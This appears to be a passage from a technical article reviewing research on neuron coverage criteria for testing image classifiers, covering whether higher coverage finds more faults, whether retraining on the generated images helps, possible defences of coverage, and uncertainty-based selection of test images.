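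The channels that become idle should include those labelled "airplane", and the early layers should hardly change. The researcher could then put the airplane images back one at a time to find out how many it takes before coverage no longer reveals the gap.

### Whether tests with higher coverage reveal more faults

Early experiments supported this claim by adding adversarial images to a test set and showing that coverage rose. But adding any images can raise coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues showed this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020) with a ResNet-20, on which 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images reached a KMNC of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%.

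Chen and colleagues therefore compared only test sets of equal size. For each of nine combinations of network and dataset, they created 500 sets with varying shares of ordinary and adversarial images (or audio clips, for a speech network). They calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. The correlation is 1 if sets with more adversarial inputs always have higher coverage, −1 if they always have lower coverage, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

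The table shows results for the six image classifiers, with 1,000 images per set. Each cell gives the lowest and highest correlation across four methods of making adversarial images. Surprise coverage is the likelihood-based version, measured on the last hidden layer.

| Network and dataset | Neuron coverage | KMNC | SNAC | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.14 to 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
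| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.25 to 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.12 | −0.18 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.36 to −0.25 | −0.62 to −0.33 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.39 to −0.06 | −0.09 to 0.34 | −0.25 to −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.34 | −0.11 to 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 to 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.24 | −0.08 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.01 |

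The correlation for neuron coverage was never above 0.34, and for ResNet-20 it was negative with all four methods. A tester who used neuron coverage to choose between two test sets of equal size would do little better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

Chen and colleagues consider surprise coverage more promising because it had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine combinations. But only two of those five involved image classifiers, and the other three involved steering and speech networks. For another image classifier, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the correlation was practically zero.

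Surprise coverage also depends heavily on its upper limit. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the 10% most surprising inputs, the correlations for ResNet-20 fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85. This may be because many adversarial images then exceeded the limit and couldn't count towards coverage.

The researchers also compared coverage with the share of images that the network misclassified, this time including sets with no adversarial images. They conclude that structural coverage generally lacks even a moderate positive correlation with this share. However, randomly drawn sets of ordinary images differ little in difficulty. ResNet-20 was 91.45% accurate, so most random sets of 1,000 images would have an error rate between about 7% and 10%. Even a useful measure might not correlate strongly with such small differences.

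Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when software deliberately raises coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, they modified two standard methods of making adversarial images. For one of them, the software looks for a small change δ to an image x that minimises

a × L(x + δ) + size(δ) + d × Σ_l D_l(x + δ)

L is low when the network misclassifies the changed image. D_l measures how unevenly activity is spread over the neurons of layer l, and is zero when they all have the same output. The constants a and d weight these terms, so a larger d puts more emphasis on spreading activity evenly.

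Spreading activity across a layer's neurons raises neuron coverage if the tester scales the outputs within each layer. Suppose a layer's four neurons output 9, 1, 1 and 1. Their scaled values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so only one neuron is active at a threshold of 0.2. If the outputs change to 4, 3, 3 and 2, the scaled values are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and three neurons are active, although the total output is still 12.

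Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks: four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two steering networks. They counted an altered image as a fault if it changed the network's answer. For each combination of network, attack method and threshold, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of successful attacks. Of the 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive, 33 were negative, and eight were undefined.

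The results show no consistent relationship between coverage and the number of defects detected. The researchers say that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, but most of the 33 negative correlations were weak. Of the correlations that were at least 0.3 in either direction, ten were negative and nine positive. For ResNet56, a CIFAR-10 classifier, the correlations were positive, between 0.52 and 0.59, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5.

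There is clearer evidence that pursuing coverage makes adversarial images harder to find. On average, 65% of attacks succeeded when d was 0, 53% when it was 1 and 35% when it was 100,000. This is unsurprising, because a larger d puts less emphasis on making the network fail.

Images with higher coverage also tended to look less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured this partly with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the activations that two sets of images produce in another network. Of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, 44 were negative and only one was strongly positive.

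Finally, raising coverage tended to push the network's answers towards particular classes. The researchers measured the balance of the answers with Pielou's evenness:

J = −Σ_i p_i log p_i / log S

Here p_i is the share of images that the network assigns to class i, and S is the number of classes. With ten classes, J is 1 if the network assigns a tenth of the images to each, and 0.30 if it assigns half to each of two classes. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and evenness, 21 were negative and three were strongly positive. The researchers explain that some classes activate more neurons than others, so a program that tries to raise coverage favours changes that lead the network to assign images to those classes.

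Tools that use coverage to guide image generation also find fewer faults than tools that attack the network directly. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, with two gradient-based attacks, using four image datasets and several networks, from LeNet-1 to ResNet-56. The networks misclassified a significantly larger share of the images from the gradient-based attacks than of those from DeepHunter (p < 0.001).

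One possible reason was that DeepHunter also rotates and blurs images, which a gradient attack can't do. But Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between a version of DeepHunter limited to changes like these and one limited to changes in pixel values, such as brightness or noise.

Adversarial images can raise coverage for reasons unrelated to faults. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues applied adversarial changes to 1,000 test images, keeping only changes that did not alter the network's answers. Yuan and colleagues expected these images to have lower coverage than the full set of 10,000, but only NLC gave that ranking. They concluded that the other criteria respond to the changes in the images, not to whether the network fails.

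Kim and colleagues question whether such altered images are weaker tests, since the changes may bring them closer to the point where the network would choose another class. To check, they created 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier with DeepCrime, a tool that plants defects resembling developers' mistakes, such as unsuitable training settings. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of the defects, and altered versions that had left the original network's answers unchanged exposed 46.

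The difference of two defects is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but it contradicts the assumption that they must be much worse. Each set missed more than half of the defects. The experiment compares only two test sets and doesn't relate the number of defects exposed to coverage, so it can't show whether a set with higher coverage would have exposed more.

Kim and colleagues also argue that a test set can be good at finding faults without high coverage. A hundred difficult images of one class might leave most channels inactive but reveal many more errors than thousands of easy photographs that cover nearly every channel.

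### Whether retraining on the new images improves the network

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually correct the faulty code. Developers of a neural network usually retrain it with the failed images included, which changes many weights at once. Dong and colleagues point out that the retrained network may be very different from the original, so finding more failures doesn't guarantee a better network.

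They tested this on 100 networks. They trained 25 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on the adversarial images from each attack, which produced the other 75. They then compared changes in coverage with changes in robustness, meaning how well a network withstands small changes to its input. One measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much the input must change before the network's answer can change.

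Larger increases in coverage weren't associated with larger improvements in robustness. The only significant relationship was a negative one between TKNC and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues also compared neuron coverage with the CLEVER score across networks, ignoring changes from retraining, and found weak negative correlations of −0.16 to −0.29.

In that comparison, Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on a given dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. The results suggest that a network with higher coverage isn't necessarily more robust, but they don't show whether one test set is better than another for the same network.

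For a more direct comparison, Yang and colleagues altered training images with DeepHunter, kept the ones that the network misclassified, and separated those that raised coverage from those that didn't. They retrained the networks separately on each group, then repeated the process on the retrained networks. If covering new neurons is valuable, the images that raised coverage should have produced better networks.

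The researchers found no significant difference on any of 11 measures, which included the share of adversarial images that fooled the network and its confidence in wrong answers. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, all above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were equally useful. A larger experiment might still find a small benefit, but this one gives no reason to prefer retraining on images that raise coverage.

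In the same study, retraining on images from either DeepHunter or the gradient attacks also significantly lowered accuracy on unaltered images (p = 0.002). Retraining on images from the gradient attacks made the networks significantly worse on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Retraining may therefore help only with the kind of images used for it.

These results concern altered versions of existing images, so they don't show what would happen if a developer added real photographs of a concept missing from the training data. Adding photographs of airfields at night would probably help a network trained without any, but it would help because the photographs are informative examples, whether or not they raise coverage.

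### Possible defences of coverage

A defender of coverage by layer could object that most of these studies pooled all the layers, which can hide large changes in the later ones. For ResNet56, Harel-Canada and colleagues list 532,490 neurons, which matches a count of every position in every feature map plus ten output units. On that count, the first 19 convolutional layers contain 58% of the neurons and the last 18 contain only 14%. If a test set activated half of the neurons in those last 18 layers for the first time, total coverage would rise by only 7 percentage points.

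Harel-Canada and colleagues aimed their changes at individual layers but measured the coverage of the whole network. Chen and colleagues measured surprise coverage on one late layer and found near-zero correlations on ImageNet, which shows that choosing a late layer isn't enough to make a measure reliable. But surprise coverage doesn't count idle channels, so this is only a partial test of the objection. The planted-defect experiment by Kim and colleagues doesn't test whether measuring coverage by layer would help find faults.

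Another objection is that adversarial images are a poor substitute for the faults that matter in practice. An imperceptible change adds no new concept to an image, so there is little reason to expect it to activate an idle airplane channel. Chen and colleagues partly tested this objection by including ordinary images that the network misclassified, and Usman and colleagues did so by using a planted trigger. Neither obtained good results for neuron coverage, but both measured whole networks, and neither examined errors caused by a particular missing concept.

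The most important defence of coverage is that it can help reveal gaps in a test set even if it is a poor target to maximise. Harel-Canada and colleagues say explicitly that they don't consider neuron coverage useless, but they warn against using it as the objective for generating tests. For example, if no test image activates a channel that responds to wheels, a person who investigates may realise that the test set has no wheels. A program that generates tests to raise coverage can activate the same channel by adding a faint pattern to an image, without adding any wheels.

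This defence doesn't justify using coverage as a score for comparing test sets, because Chen and colleagues found weak correlations without trying to maximise coverage. It also doesn't show that the map is useful. To test that, a researcher could label 1,000 new images that activate idle channels in the last block and 1,000 random images of the same classes. If the network misclassified 15% of the first group and 10% of the second, the difference would be more than three standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 300 images in each group, the same difference would be about 1.9 standard errors, which is weaker evidence.

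Guo and colleagues still list the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem in their 2025 survey, which covers papers published up to April of that year. Kim and colleagues note that the field lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults for comparing criteria, and suggest using planted defects instead. They also say that Input Domain Coverage, which learns its features from the images, correlates strongly with fault detection.

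### Selecting images by the network's uncertainty

A tester who mainly wants to find errors can select images about which the network is uncertain. One simple score uses the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes:

uncertainty(x) = 1 − Σ_i p_i(x)²

If the probabilities for three classes are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.58. If they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.04. The tester runs the candidate pool through the network once, sorts the images by this score, and has people label the highest-scoring ones. This method needs no threshold, reference set or choice of layers.

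Uncertainty is more closely related to errors than coverage is, because a network that gives two classes similar probabilities is fairly likely to pick the wrong one. But selecting images by uncertainty misses confident errors. If a network assigned a probability of 0.98 to "harbour" for an airfield with a row of parked airplanes, the image would rank near the bottom, even if the test set contained no other airplanes. It would rank much higher if images were selected to activate the idle airplane channel.

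Uncertain images can also be very similar to one another, because the uncertainty score doesn't depend on which images the tester has already selected. Suppose the 100 most uncertain images in a pool include 45 errors, 35 of which are confusions between the same two breeds of dog. Another 100 images, selected to fill gaps in coverage, include only 15 errors, but these involve 12 different concepts. The first selection is better for finding as many errors as possible, and the second for finding different kinds of error. A comparison of the two methods should therefore count both errors and their causes, using the same number of labelled images for each method.

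A tester can also combine the methods by finding the images that activate a gap and labelling the most uncertain of them first. This may reveal a problem with airplanes sooner, but if the tester labels only the 30 most uncertain of 300 airplane images, the error rate on those 30 will probably be higher than on all 300. To estimate accuracy on airplanes, the tester should therefore use a separate random sample of images that people have confirmed to contain airplanes.
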